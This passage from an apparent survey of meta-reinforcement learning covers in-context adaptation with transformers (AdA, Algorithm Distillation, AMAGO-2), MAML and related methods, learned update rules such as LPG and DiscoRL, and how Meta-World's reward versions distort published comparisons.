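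This is why the labelled agent at door 7 never learned to search. A wall colour, room layout or starting position can identify a task as well as an explicit label can, particularly if there are few training tasks. The network might still learn to search, but the objective does not require it to. If it does not learn, it may repeat the same failed action in a task with an unfamiliar clue, even though it has a memory and observes that it earned no reward.

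Designers can prevent this by hiding the clues, as Meta-World does when it replaces the goal's coordinates with zeros in its meta-learning sets. They can also train on so many tasks that recognising each one becomes impractical. Duan and colleagues' 1,000 combinations of maze and target seem to have been enough, since the agent found targets faster on its second attempt even in mazes it had never seen. Later agents with transformer memories, such as DeepMind's AdA, train on far larger sets of tasks.

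## In-context adaptation with transformers and large task sets

DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent) is essentially RL² on a much larger scale, with a transformer as its memory and billions of training tasks. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* presents the history of the field as a path towards this agent.

### Attention as memory

A recurrent network compresses its whole history into a fixed-size hidden state, whereas a transformer keeps a separate entry for each recent step and retrieves the relevant ones through attention. The transformer computes a query vector q from the current step, and each stored step i has a key vector kᵢ and a content vector vᵢ. The output is an average of the content vectors, weighted in proportion to exp(q · kᵢ/√D), where D is the dimension of the key vectors. Training shapes the queries and keys so that useful steps get large weights. However,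 computation grows with the square of the history's length.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) compared networks of equal total size with different types of memory. The transformer adapted best, and a plain recurrent network failed to adapt. A recurrent network with attention over 64 stored entries made up most of the difference, so attention seems to matter more than the rest of the transformer's design. They trained each design only once, but report that results varied little between runs.

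### The XLand 2.0 task generator

AdA trains in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D environment seen in first person. Each task combines a world (the terrain and objects), a goal, a set of production rules and sometimes other players. The agent earns reward only while the goal is satisfied.

A production rule makes objects react with one another. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. If the goal requires a purple cube and the rule is hidden, the agent has to experiment. Some combinations destroy objects it needs, and it must then wait for the next attempt, when the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA gets one to six attempts at each training task.

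XLand 2.0 can produce more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The main single-player agent trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, where a game is a goal with its rules. Many of these tasks therefore share the same rules and differ only in layout.

### Choosing tasks and starting from a teacher

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. AdA's training therefore keeps an archive of tasks on which the agent's estimated regret is high, meaning that it could do much better than it does. Mastered tasks have low regret, and so do impossible ones, because no policy could do better. The procedure, called prioritised level replay, works as follows:

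1. With a fixed probability, train on a task from the archive.
2. Otherwise, draw a new task and estimate the agent's regret on its last attempt.
3. If this estimate is higher than the lowest in the archive, replace that task with the new one.

The true regret is unknown, so prioritised replay estimates it from signals such as errors in the agent's predictions. Using only the last attempt favours tasks that the agent still finds hard after it has had time to adapt. A simpler method filters tasks by comparing the agent's score with that of a policy that does nothing. Both methods did far better than random selection, and prioritised replay had the larger advantage when the agent got many attempts. The selected tasks also became more complex during training, although neither method directly selected for complexity.

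Large transformers were hard to train from scratch. A model with 265 million transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. Bauer and colleagues solved this with kickstarting, in which the smaller model acted as the larger one's teacher for the first 4 billion steps. The larger model then clearly outperformed the smaller one. Kickstarting helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the comparison included the teacher's experience. Bauer and colleagues suspect that a fresh start lets the student avoid poor features that the teacher learned early on.

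### AdA on held-out tasks

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks not used in training. Giving it more attempts raised its last-attempt score on over 80% of the tasks. The ability to adapt did not reduce its first-attempt performance, which matched that of an agent trained with only one attempt per task.

AdA and human players also attempted the same 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved over a similar number of attempts, but comparing their absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. In one task, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the right pair, then became faster at collecting and combining them.

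The generated test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they mostly test new combinations of familiar objects and rules. The hand-designed tasks are a better test of how broadly AdA can adapt. In one of them, humans could use one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

AdA also benefited from demonstrations, although it had never trained with them. When an expert controlled the first attempt, AdA did better in all later attempts than it did without the demonstration, but it did not match the expert.

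### What scale contributed

Bauer and colleagues varied three kinds of scale:

| What they varied | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | 6 to 265 million parameters | higher scores, especially after several attempts |
| Memory length | about 600 to 4,200 steps | higher scores, especially after several attempts |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | higher scores with more tasks, especially for the larger model |

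The gains were often greatest on the tasks where AdA did worst. For model size and memory, the results lie roughly on a straight line on logarithmic scales. The evidence on the number of tasks is more limited because it comes from only two pools. The larger pool also had ten times as many games, so part of its benefit may come from more varied rules. The largest model was not always the best choice once computation was taken into account.

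Longer training trials also helped agents keep adapting. Agents trained with up to six attempts per trial stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Those trained with up to 24 attempts, and a memory lengthened to match, kept adapting for more than 30 minutes. Extending the memory without adding training attempts did not help, because the agents had never learned to use the extra history.

### Algorithm Distillation

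AdA needs a simulator in which it can act throughout training. Algorithm Distillation instead trains a transformer on recorded data. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, proceed in three steps:

1. Train a separate agent on each of many tasks with an ordinary algorithm, and save everything it does from its first clumsy attempts to its last successful ones.
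2. Train a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the history up to that point, including the current observation.
3. On a new task, let the transformer act and add its own experience to the history, with its weights fixed.

The recorded agents improve over time, so the transformer can predict their later actions accurately only if it learns how experience leads to better behaviour. To learn this, it needs a history that spans several episodes, and in one test it needed two to four to learn a nearly optimal procedure. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour mostly failed to learn from its own mistakes, because its data contained no examples of improvement.

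Laskin and colleagues tested the method in small dark rooms, where the agent knew its own position but had to find a hidden goal. In one version it had to find a key and then a door, which gave 6,561 possible tasks. Training included fewer than 2,000 of them, yet the agent performed nearly optimally on mostly unseen tasks. The method matched RL² in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in a 3D water maze.

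The transformer also learned new tasks with less data than the algorithm it imitated. One reason is that the original algorithm pooled experience from many parallel copies, while the transformer imitated the progress of a single copy. Skipping episodes in the recorded histories also reduced the data needed, because the transformer then learned to improve in larger steps. This comparison covers only new tasks and leaves out the training of the thousands of agents that produced the data.

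A bandit experiment shows how imitation can generalise better than maximising reward. The good arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in testing. RL² did well on the training distribution but poorly after the switch, whereas Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the hand-designed algorithm it had imitated. This is probably because the hand-designed algorithm has no built-in preference for odd arms, so its histories show how to search all of them. RL² could earn more reward in training by favouring odd arms, like the agent that learned to search only doors 1 to 5.

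### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer to predict the optimal action directly. Each training example contains a state s, a set D of recorded interactions with one task, and the optimal action a* for that state. The loss, averaged over many tasks and over sets of different sizes, is −log M(a* | s, D), where M is the probability that the transformer gives to a*. The interactions can come from a poor policy or even random actions, but someone must supply the optimal action for each example.

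The transformer can learn a new task from a fixed dataset, in which case it takes the action with the highest probability. It can also start with no data and collect its own by sampling actions from its predictions. In the ten-door example, a perfectly trained transformer would spread its probability evenly over the doors not yet ruled out, so it would search without having been trained to explore.

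Lee and colleagues prove that this method is equivalent to posterior sampling under certain conditions. It therefore has the same weakness and would never pull the informative arm in the eleven-arm bandit.

On five-armed bandits, the model matched Thompson sampling when learning from fixed data and explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms. It also discovered hidden structure in problems where rewards depended linearly on unknown features of the arms, matching an algorithm designed for such problems even though its training data came from one that ignored the structure. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) extends the approach to data that contain preferences instead of rewards.

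### AMAGO-2 and uneven rewards

Adding new kinds of task to meta-learning brings back the problem of uneven reward scales. PopArt normalises separately for each task, which requires task labels that a meta-learner does not have. Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, argue that uneven reward scales can stop progress long before an agent has trained on enough different tasks to learn how to adapt to new ones.

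Their solution is to turn both the critic's and the actor's training into classification. The critic assigns probabilities to a fixed list of returns, as in BRC. Before that, a logarithmic transformation compresses large returns, so that 10 becomes about 2.4 and 1,000 becomes about 6.9. The actor imitates a recorded action a only if the critic rates it above the policy's average action. Its loss is

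−log π(a | h) if Q(h, a) is above average, and 0 otherwise,

where h is the transformer's summary of the history. An action that is better by 0.1 therefore counts as much as one that is better by 1,000.

In the most direct test, Grigsby and colleagues used five Procgen games, multiplying the rewards of the easiest by 100 and dividing those of another by 10. A standard actor-critic version still learned the easiest game but failed to improve on the other four, while the classification version was far less affected. On 27 memory tasks whose returns all lay between −1 and 1, the two versions performed similarly. Both results support the idea that reward scale causes the problem. On ten Atari games with unclipped rewards, the classification version did much better on eight but worse on the other two.

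On the 45 training tasks of Meta-World's ML45, AMAGO-2 more than doubled the success rate originally reported for RL² after 100 million steps, and most of the gain came from the critic. Grigsby and colleagues consider 45 tasks too few for an agent to learn to adapt to the five held-out ones. In their tests on 68 grid-world tasks with written instructions, a second attempt helped on only a small number of them.

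AMAGO-2 suggests XLand-MiniGrid, which has millions of grid-world tasks, as a better place to study adaptation. It could also let researchers outside DeepMind test the ideas behind AdA with less compute. The AMAGO-2 experiments did not attempt to reproduce AdA itself, which would require DeepMind's 3D simulator and about 100 billion training steps.

### Unseen kinds of grid-world task

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, independently trained a version of Algorithm Distillation and confirmed that it can improve on unseen tasks with fixed weights. But in dark-room tasks its returns sometimes dropped sharply, and it often took several episodes to recover.

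Their alternative, CV-ICRL, also predicts a value at each step and adds it to the transformer's input history. In training, the target is the average return of the recorded agent at that stage of its learning. The value gives the transformer a rough measure of how competent its recent behaviour is, and reduces the influence of a single unlucky episode.

All the weights were trained. The average return was about 0.94, compared with 0.92 for Algorithm Distillation, on six kinds of Minigrid task with 20 unseen layouts or variations of each. Sudden drops became less frequent on five of the six kinds of task. Removing the value from the history reduced performance, which supports the claim that the transformer uses it.

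Zhang and colleagues then trained one model on all six kinds of task and tested it on four others. CV-ICRL adapted faster and earned more reward than the other methods. This is evidence of generalisation to new tasks, but all ten kinds come from the same suite and use the same symbols for objects. The code and data are public.

### A transformer with weights set by hand

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, ask whether a single set of transformer weights could work across different domains. They prove that it can for policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of a given policy without improving it. Each layer of their transformer performs one update

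v(s) ← v(s) + α Σⱼ bⱼ κ(sⱼ, s),

where bⱼ = rⱼ + γv(sⱼ₊₁) − v(sⱼ) is the error in the value estimate at recorded state sⱼ, and α is the step size. The kernel κ(x, y) = exp(x · y/δ) measures how similar two states are, so each error mostly corrects the values of similar states. Thirty layers perform thirty updates.

He and colleagues set the attention weights by hand to carry out this calculation, and training adjusted only the step sizes. The experiments therefore show that a transformer can represent a general method for estimating values, but not that ordinary training would find one.

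Step sizes trained on one kind of Meta-World task transferred across two pick-and-place tasks, placing an object on a shelf and sliding a plate, but failed on pressing a button, which needed a very different δ. The theory predicts such failures, because a fixed δ suits only some value functions. The tests covered only states early in each episode, and the agent never had to choose an action. They measured the consistency of successive estimates, which is a weaker test than comparing the estimates with the true values.

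### New combinations of familiar rules

In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict the next image from an action and a set of recorded transitions, then froze its weights. In one grid-world, hidden rules change what the movement commands do. The model trained on one rule at a time and had to predict the effects of unseen pairs of rules. The table shows how often its predictions were correct and how often a planner using them reached its goal.

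| Recorded transitions | Correct predictions, % | Goals reached, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 7.7 |
| 256 with the right rules, same layout | 69.1 | 42.3 |
| 256 with the right rules, different layout | 69.1 | 40.8 |
| 256 with the wrong rules, same layout | 22.0 | 2.4 |
| One transition repeated 256 times | 36.8 | 8.2 |

The model uses information about the rules, since a different layout makes almost no difference and the wrong rules make predictions worse than no data. But the transitions came from random actions taken before the test, so the agent did not have to learn how to explore.

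More training did not always improve control. The gain in goal-reaching from the recorded transitions peaked at 45.9 percentage points, then fell to 26.6 at the largest training budget. Prediction errors on unseen pairs also rose, even as errors on the training rules fell. Yan and colleagues think the model overfitted to the rules it had seen one at a time. Each budget had only one training run, but the decline persisted when they replaced the planner's learned estimates of distance to the goal with exact ones.

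### One hundred unseen cars

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) tested in-context adaptation in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, dimensions, engine type and other properties were. They then trained agents on the most typical 80% and tested them on the remaining 100 or so.

SPARC trains two policies at once. An expert policy receives the car's properties and compresses them into a short code. A second policy learns to predict this code from the last 50 observations and actions, so it can drive without receiving the car's properties. It processes this history with a small convolutional network, not a transformer. All the weights were trained and then kept fixed during testing, with three runs per method. The table shows the percentage of unseen cars that completed a lap.

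| Agent | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
| Observation and history | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| RMA, which trains the two policies in sequence | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 |
| SPARC | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Observation and the car's true properties | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

SPARC completed the most laps overall among the agents that did not receive the car's properties. But an agent without memory could drive most of the unseen cars, so adaptation accounts for only a small part of the success on the two easier tracks. The agent that received the car's properties did worst on those tracks, perhaps because it had never learned what such unusual values meant. Driving these cars is a variation on a familiar task, although many of them lie outside the range seen in training.

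The Gran Turismo code is proprietary and the game runs only on PlayStation consoles, so this result is hard for outsiders to repeat. Grooten and colleagues have released code for a smaller test, in which simulated robots face stronger winds than in training. In that test, SPARC had the highest average return on two of the three robots.

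## Meta-learned starting points and learning rules

RL² and AdA adapt through memory, but meta-learning can also prepare an agent for fine-tuning. In that case, the outer loop learns either the initial weights or the update rule.

### How MAML works

Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that already perform well. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) looks for weights that perform well after a little fine-tuning. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed it for any network that learns by gradient descent. In reinforcement learning, each round of training works as follows:

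1. Draw a batch of tasks from the training distribution.
2. On each task i, collect a few episodes with the shared starting weights θ.
3. In the inner loop, take a gradient step on each task separately: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). The loss Lᵢ is the negative of the expected return, and α is the step size.
4. Collect new episodes on each task with its adapted weights θᵢ′.
5. In the outer loop, update the starting weights: θ ← θ − β∇Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′), where β is another step size.

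The loss in the last step depends on the adapted weights, but the update changes the starting weights. MAML therefore has to work out how a change in θ would alter the result of the inner step. By the chain rule, the gradient for task i is

(I − αHᵢ) ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ′),

where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of Lᵢ at θ. The part with Hᵢ is the second-order term. It accounts for the loss's curvature, which makes the inner gradient itself change as θ moves.

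This term takes a lot of computation, so first-order MAML leaves it out and uses only ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ′). On an image recognition benchmark, Finn and colleagues found that this made the network's computation about a third faster and barely changed the accuracy (48.1%, compared with 48.7% for full MAML).

### Reptile

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, simplified the method further. Their algorithm, Reptile, trains on one task for k steps, which turns the starting weights θ into θ′, then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result:

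θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ).

With one gradient step (k = 1), this is the same on average as multi-task training on the sum of the losses. With more steps, the result differs because each gradient depends on the parameters produced by the previous steps.

Nichol and colleagues show that, for small steps, the average updates of MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile each combine two directions. The first reduces the average loss across tasks, as multi-task training does. The second makes gradients from different batches of data on the same task agree more, so that a step based on one batch also helps on the others. With two batches, the weight of the second direction relative to the first is 2α for MAML, α for first-order MAML and α/2 for Reptile. Taking more inner steps increases this weight for all three.

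Reptile did about as well as MAML on image recognition, but Nichol and colleagues had only negative results in reinforcement learning, where multi-task training was a strong baseline. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) points out that Reptile saves time and memory but does not directly optimise for fast learning.

### An example with two losses

Suppose the agent has a single weight θ and two tasks. The loss is ½θ² on task A and 0.9(θ − 1)² on task B, so the minima are at 0 and 1 and the curvatures are 1 and 1.8. Multi-task training minimises the sum of the losses, which gives θ = 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64. This is closer to B's minimum because B's loss has the higher curvature.

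With an inner step size of 0.5, one step on A halves the distance to its minimum, while one step on B removes 90% of the distance. The losses after one step are therefore 0.125θ² and 0.009(θ − 1)². MAML minimises their sum, giving a starting point of θ = 0.018/0.268, or about 0.07. This is close to A's minimum because a single step gets most of the way to B's minimum from anywhere.

The table gives the mean loss on the two tasks after different numbers of fine-tuning steps.

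| Training method | Starting weight | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0.0065 | 0.0001 |
| Reptile, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.021 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 |
| First-order MAML | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.007 | 0.0011 | below 0.0001 |
| MAML | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

MAML's starting weight gives the highest loss before fine-tuning and the lowest after one step. With more steps, every loss approaches zero and the starting weight stops mattering, so MAML's advantage here depends on taking only a few steps.

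In this example the gradients are exact, so enough steps always lead to the minimum. The advantage can last longer when data are scarce. Finn and colleagues trained networks to predict sine waves of varying height and phase, then gave them five points from a new wave. An ordinarily pretrained network had a squared error of 2.41 after one step and 2.19 after ten, whereas MAML's error fell from 0.67 to 0.35. Five points are too few to determine a curve without prior information about its shape. Pretraining on all the waves at once had mostly trained the network to predict their average, which is a poor guide to any particular wave.

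### The original locomotion results

Finn and colleagues tested MAML in reinforcement learning on a point that had to reach a goal and on two simulated robots, a cheetah and a four-legged "ant". The robots had to run either at a target speed or in a target direction, forwards or backwards. The policies had two hidden layers of 100 units and received no information about the goal, speed or direction.

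The table shows average returns after different numbers of gradient steps. For comparison, Finn and colleagues trained a version that kept the network fixed during adaptation and adjusted only a few extra numbers in its input.

| Task and method | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, MAML | −40.4 | −11.7 | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| Point, extra inputs only | −42.4 | −13.9 | −5.2 | −3.2 |
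| Cheetah direction, MAML | −50.7 | 293.2 | 313.5 | 315.7 |
| Cheetah direction, extra inputs only | −40.5 | −44.1 | −38.3 | −42.5 |

After a single update, the cheetah ran in the right direction. On the robot tasks, MAML also adapted much faster than a policy pretrained on all the tasks, which sometimes did worse than a policy with random weights. The pretrained policy was at a particular disadvantage in the direction task. Its input didn't include the required direction, and the rewards for running forwards and backwards cancel out on average, so pretraining did little to encourage running at all.

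These results made MAML a landmark in 2017, although the speed tests used only variations of the training task and the agent had already practised both running directions. A single update for the cheetah used 20 episodes of 200 time steps, or 4,000 time steps, while an agent with memory can change its behaviour in the middle of an episode. Meta-training required far more data. With 40 tasks per round and 500 rounds, the inner steps alone used 80 million time steps.

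### Why the gradients are noisy

MAML needs so many episodes because it has to estimate its gradients from trial and error. A basic policy gradient adds up ∇log π(a|s) for the actions in an episode, each multiplied by the return that followed. A good action therefore gets a low weight if later actions were bad or the agent was unlucky. Averaging over four times as many episodes only halves the typical error.

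This noise affects both loops of MAML. The inner step moves the weights in a partly random direction, and the outer loop then estimates the gradient of the resulting policy's return from another limited set of episodes. The second-order term must also be estimated. Beck and colleagues note that researchers often collect several episodes with each policy to reduce this variance. Value-based updates are a poor substitute in the inner loop because they generally need many more steps to propagate reward information.

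### Fast learning or reusable features?

MAML's starting weights could work well because they let a few steps change the whole network substantially, or because they already contain features that suit every task, so that little has to change. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tried to distinguish these explanations.

Their most direct evidence comes from image recognition. After ordinary MAML training, they froze every layer except the last while adapting to new tasks. Accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's activity before and after normal adaptation. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity was above 0.9 in the earlier layers and below 0.5 in the last.

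This led to a simpler algorithm, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), in which the inner loop updates only the last layer during both training and testing. The outer loop still trains the whole network. Raghu and colleagues tested it on three of the original reinforcement learning problems, with three runs per method. The table shows average returns and standard deviations.

| Task | MAML | ANIL |
|---|---|---|
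| Cheetah direction | 170.4 ± 21.0 | 363.2 ± 14.8 |
| Cheetah speed | −139.0 ± 18.9 | −120.9 ± 6.3 |
| Point navigation | −20.3 ± 3.2 | −20.1 ± 2.3 |

Adapting the last layer was enough on these problems. The evidence that MAML itself mostly reuses features is weaker in reinforcement learning, because Raghu and colleagues did not repeat the freezing and similarity tests there, and two algorithms can earn similar returns in different ways. The networks were also small, and the tasks differed only in a goal, speed or direction, so the agent could use most of what it knew about moving on every task. A new kind of task might require changes in earlier layers.

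MAML's results were also hard to reproduce. Raghu and colleagues had trouble running the original code and used another implementation. With it, MAML's return on the cheetah direction task was 170, compared with 293 in the original paper. They think large differences between runs may explain the discrepancy. This 123-point difference is large relative to the 193-point gap between MAML and ANIL, so the results are poor evidence that ANIL is better.

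Reusing features may not be the best strategy when the test data look very different from the meta-training data. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites BOIL, which does the reverse of ANIL by adapting the earlier layers and keeping the last one fixed. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL on image datasets other than the one used for meta-training, but this doesn't establish whether the same holds for agents.

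### Learning the update rule

MAML learns the starting weights but keeps a hand-designed gradient update. Some related methods also learn the step size, or a matrix that rescales the gradient in different directions. Learning the whole update rule serves a different purpose, because the rule can train a new network in a different environment, whereas starting weights fit only one network and one set of observations and actions. Training may still take thousands of episodes, but a better rule would make it more efficient.

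Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). An ordinary actor-critic algorithm tells the agent to predict its return and specifies how to use the prediction. LPG has to discover both. Its agent outputs a policy π and a vector y of 30 numbers that have no meaning at first. Training works as follows:

1. The agent acts for 20 steps.
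2. A recurrent network, which is the learned rule, reads these steps backwards. At each step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the vector y for the current and next states.
3. The rule outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ.
4. The agent changes its weights in the direction ∇log π(a|s) π̂ − c∇KL(y ‖ ŷ). A positive π̂ makes the action more likely, and the second term moves y towards its target. The constant c sets the balance between them.
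5. After several such updates, the outer loop adjusts the rule to increase the agent's return.

The rule receives the probability of the action taken, but not the state itself or which action it was, so it can work with a lookup table or a large image network, and with any number of actions.

The outer loop computes a meta-gradient by differentiating the agent's return with respect to the rule's parameters, through the agent's updates. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) notes that doing this over an agent's entire training would run into memory limits. LPG therefore differentiates through only a short window of updates at a time, which can favour rules that help soon over rules that help later.

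### From toy worlds to Atari

Oh and colleagues trained LPG on 15 very simple environments. Five were grids with objects in fixed places, five were grids where the objects moved between episodes, and five were chains of states in which the first action determined a reward at the end. LPG outperformed A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on most of them.

The vector y contained much the same information as a value function. A small network could recover the true values from y almost as accurately as a standard method had learned them, and could also recover values for lower discount factors. When Oh and colleagues gave the rule an ordinary value function and let it learn only the policy update, it did much worse and was not clearly better than A2C. Learning what to predict was therefore important in these environments, but it also made meta-training unstable, and removing any one of several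 stabilising techniques caused problems.

They then used the fixed rule to train new agents on Atari. These agents exceeded human performance on 14 games, although the rule had been learned in toy environments, mostly with agents that used lookup tables. LPG still did worse than A2C overall, though it beat A2C on Tutankham. It learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a poor strategy in Yars' Revenge. The researchers also had to choose settings such as the learning rate by hand, as they would for an ordinary algorithm.

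Performance on Atari improved as the number of toy environments grew, and the chains with delayed rewards especially helped. So the choice of training environments matters as much for a learned rule as the choice of tasks does for a policy. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) later selected LPG's training environments automatically to improve generalisation.

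### DiscoRL

Google DeepMind later applied the idea to much harder environments. *disco rl*, the project page for the Nature article "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a rule called DiscoRL. As in LPG, a network determines how each agent updates its policy and its predictions, some of which have no predefined meaning. Hundreds of agents in different environments share this network, and meta-gradients from all of them improve it.

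The number in each rule's name is the number of environments used to discover it.

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Held-out environments |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | Procgen, DeepMind Lab, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | the same 57 games, 16 Procgen games and 30 DeepMind Lab tasks | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

In the tests on held-out environments, the learning rule stays fixed, but each agent starts with new weights and learns from experience in the test environment. The project page's term "zero-shot" therefore applies only to the rule. The tests measure how well a learning algorithm generalises, not whether a trained policy can handle an unseen task.

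DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several demanding benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than those used to discover it. Performance rose as the researchers added more, and more varied, discovery environments, which extends LPG's result from toy worlds to complex games. The Atari results for both rules, and the Procgen and DeepMind Lab results for Disco103, come from environments used for discovery, so results on held-out environments are better evidence that the algorithm is general.

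The learned predictions carried information beyond that in a value function, including about upcoming large rewards and how random the policy would soon become. DeepMind has released the code and Disco103's weights under an open licence, so others can train agents with the rule without repeating the compute-intensive discovery process.

### Ways of finding a rule

Meta-gradients are only one way to find a learning algorithm. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several others:

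- Black-box learning trains a neural network to act as the rule. For LPG they used meta-gradients, and otherwise evolution strategies. These try many random changes to the network's weights, train agents with each version, and move the weights towards the versions whose agents did best.
- Black-box distillation copies this network into another of the same size or smaller.
- Symbolic distillation searches for a formula that gives nearly the same outputs as the network.
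- Language-model proposal starts from a human-designed algorithm. The model suggests a change in code, receives the resulting score, and tries again. Goldie and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini.

They applied these methods to different parts of a learning algorithm. One was LPO, which replaces the part of PPO that discourages large changes to the policy. Others were optimisers, which turn gradients into weight changes. The simplest optimiser received only the weight, its gradient and running averages of past gradients. OPEN, a more elaborate optimiser, also received information such as how much training remained and how many neurons were dormant.

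| Learned component | Result on unseen environments |
|---|---|
| LPO | the language model's version did best, despite doing worst on the training environments |
| Simple optimiser | the language model's version did best by far |
| OPEN without memory | the language model and symbolic distillation failed; a same-size copy sometimes did slightly better than the original |
| OPEN with memory | the language model's version beat the original network; distilled copies did poorly |
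| LPG | distilled copies had higher average scores, with wide uncertainty |

The language model succeeded because it stayed close to algorithms that people had already refined on many problems, which tend to generalise well. Its version of LPO was close to PPO, and its best replacement for OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam, a standard optimiser. Its optimisers also used learning rates tuned separately for each environment, including the test environments. This tuning takes experience that a fully learned optimiser does not need.

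The method also requires a good algorithm to start from. Goldie and colleagues had no such algorithm for LPG, whose prediction vector has no standard counterpart, so they left the language model out of that test. The language model failed on OPEN without memory, probably because it could not make good use of so many inputs, even with a description of each. A stronger model than o3-mini, which dates from early 2025, might do better.

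The methods also differ greatly in how much experience they need. Black-box learning needs a very large amount, because every candidate rule has to train agents. Distillation needs no additional experience, since the copy learns from artificial inputs, and using a language model requires testing only tens of candidates. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend trying a language model when the rule has few, easily understood inputs and there is a good algorithm to start from. For rules with many inputs, they recommend black-box learning, followed by distillation into a network of the same size unless the rule has a long memory.

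These recommendations rest on a single meta-training run for each method. Goldie and colleagues tested each resulting rule by training agents with 16 random seeds. This measures how much the agents vary, but not how much the rule would vary across repeated searches. Their LPG scores are relative to the original network's scores, so the experiment does not retest LPG against A2C.

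## Benchmark versions, baselines and statistics

Meta-World's developers replaced its reward functions after the first release without clearly marking the change, so later papers compared scores from agents trained on different rewards. *Meta-World+* provides both sets of rewards and reruns several well-known methods on each.

### Two sets of reward functions

McLean and colleagues call the original rewards V1 and the replacements V2. The V1 rewards all derive from one pick-and-place template, which rewarded the agent for following a fixed sequence of steps: move the gripper above the object, lower it, close it, lift the object, carry it to the goal and lower it. For other tasks, the designers removed the steps that did not apply. On some tasks, an agent could optimise the resulting reward and still rarely succeed. The template also tracked whether the gripper had already closed, so the reward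 could depend on past events, and a task with such a reward is not strictly an MDP.

For V2, the designers wrote a mostly separate reward function for each of the 50 tasks. Each function scores several conditions from 0 to 1, such as the gripper being close to the object, where 1 means fully met. If two conditions must both hold, it combines their scores a and b as ab/(a + b − ab). Two scores of 0.5 give about 0.33, while a score of 1 leaves the other unchanged. It then multiplies the result by 10. With these rewards, PPO reached about 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks within 20 million steps.

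In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step, while the V2 reward rises from 0 to 10. V2 rewards have a similar range on every task, but V1 ranges vary widely, so tasks with large V1 rewards can dominate the training of a shared critic, as in multi-game Atari training. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1,200 per step has a discounted value of 120,000 and a steady reward of 10 has a value of 1,000. A 1% error in the larger value would therefore add more to the squared error than predicting zero for the smaller one.

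McLean and colleagues found that the critic of a multi-task soft actor-critic agent had a much lower loss with V2 rewards. Every multi-task method they tested also succeeded more often with V2, which is better evidence than the lower loss because smaller rewards produce smaller errors anyway.

### Published scores and reruns

The table compares published success rates on MT10 with the reruns by McLean and colleagues. The published rates are those listed in the paper that introduced MOORE.

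| Method | Rewards behind the published score | Published, % | Rerun on V1, % | Rerun on V2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft modularisation | V1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | V2 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | V2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published scores, MOORE leads soft modularisation by about 17 points. When both methods use V2 rewards, soft modularisation is slightly ahead, and when both use V1 rewards, it leads by 10 points. Most of MOORE's published lead therefore seems to come from the difference in reward versions.

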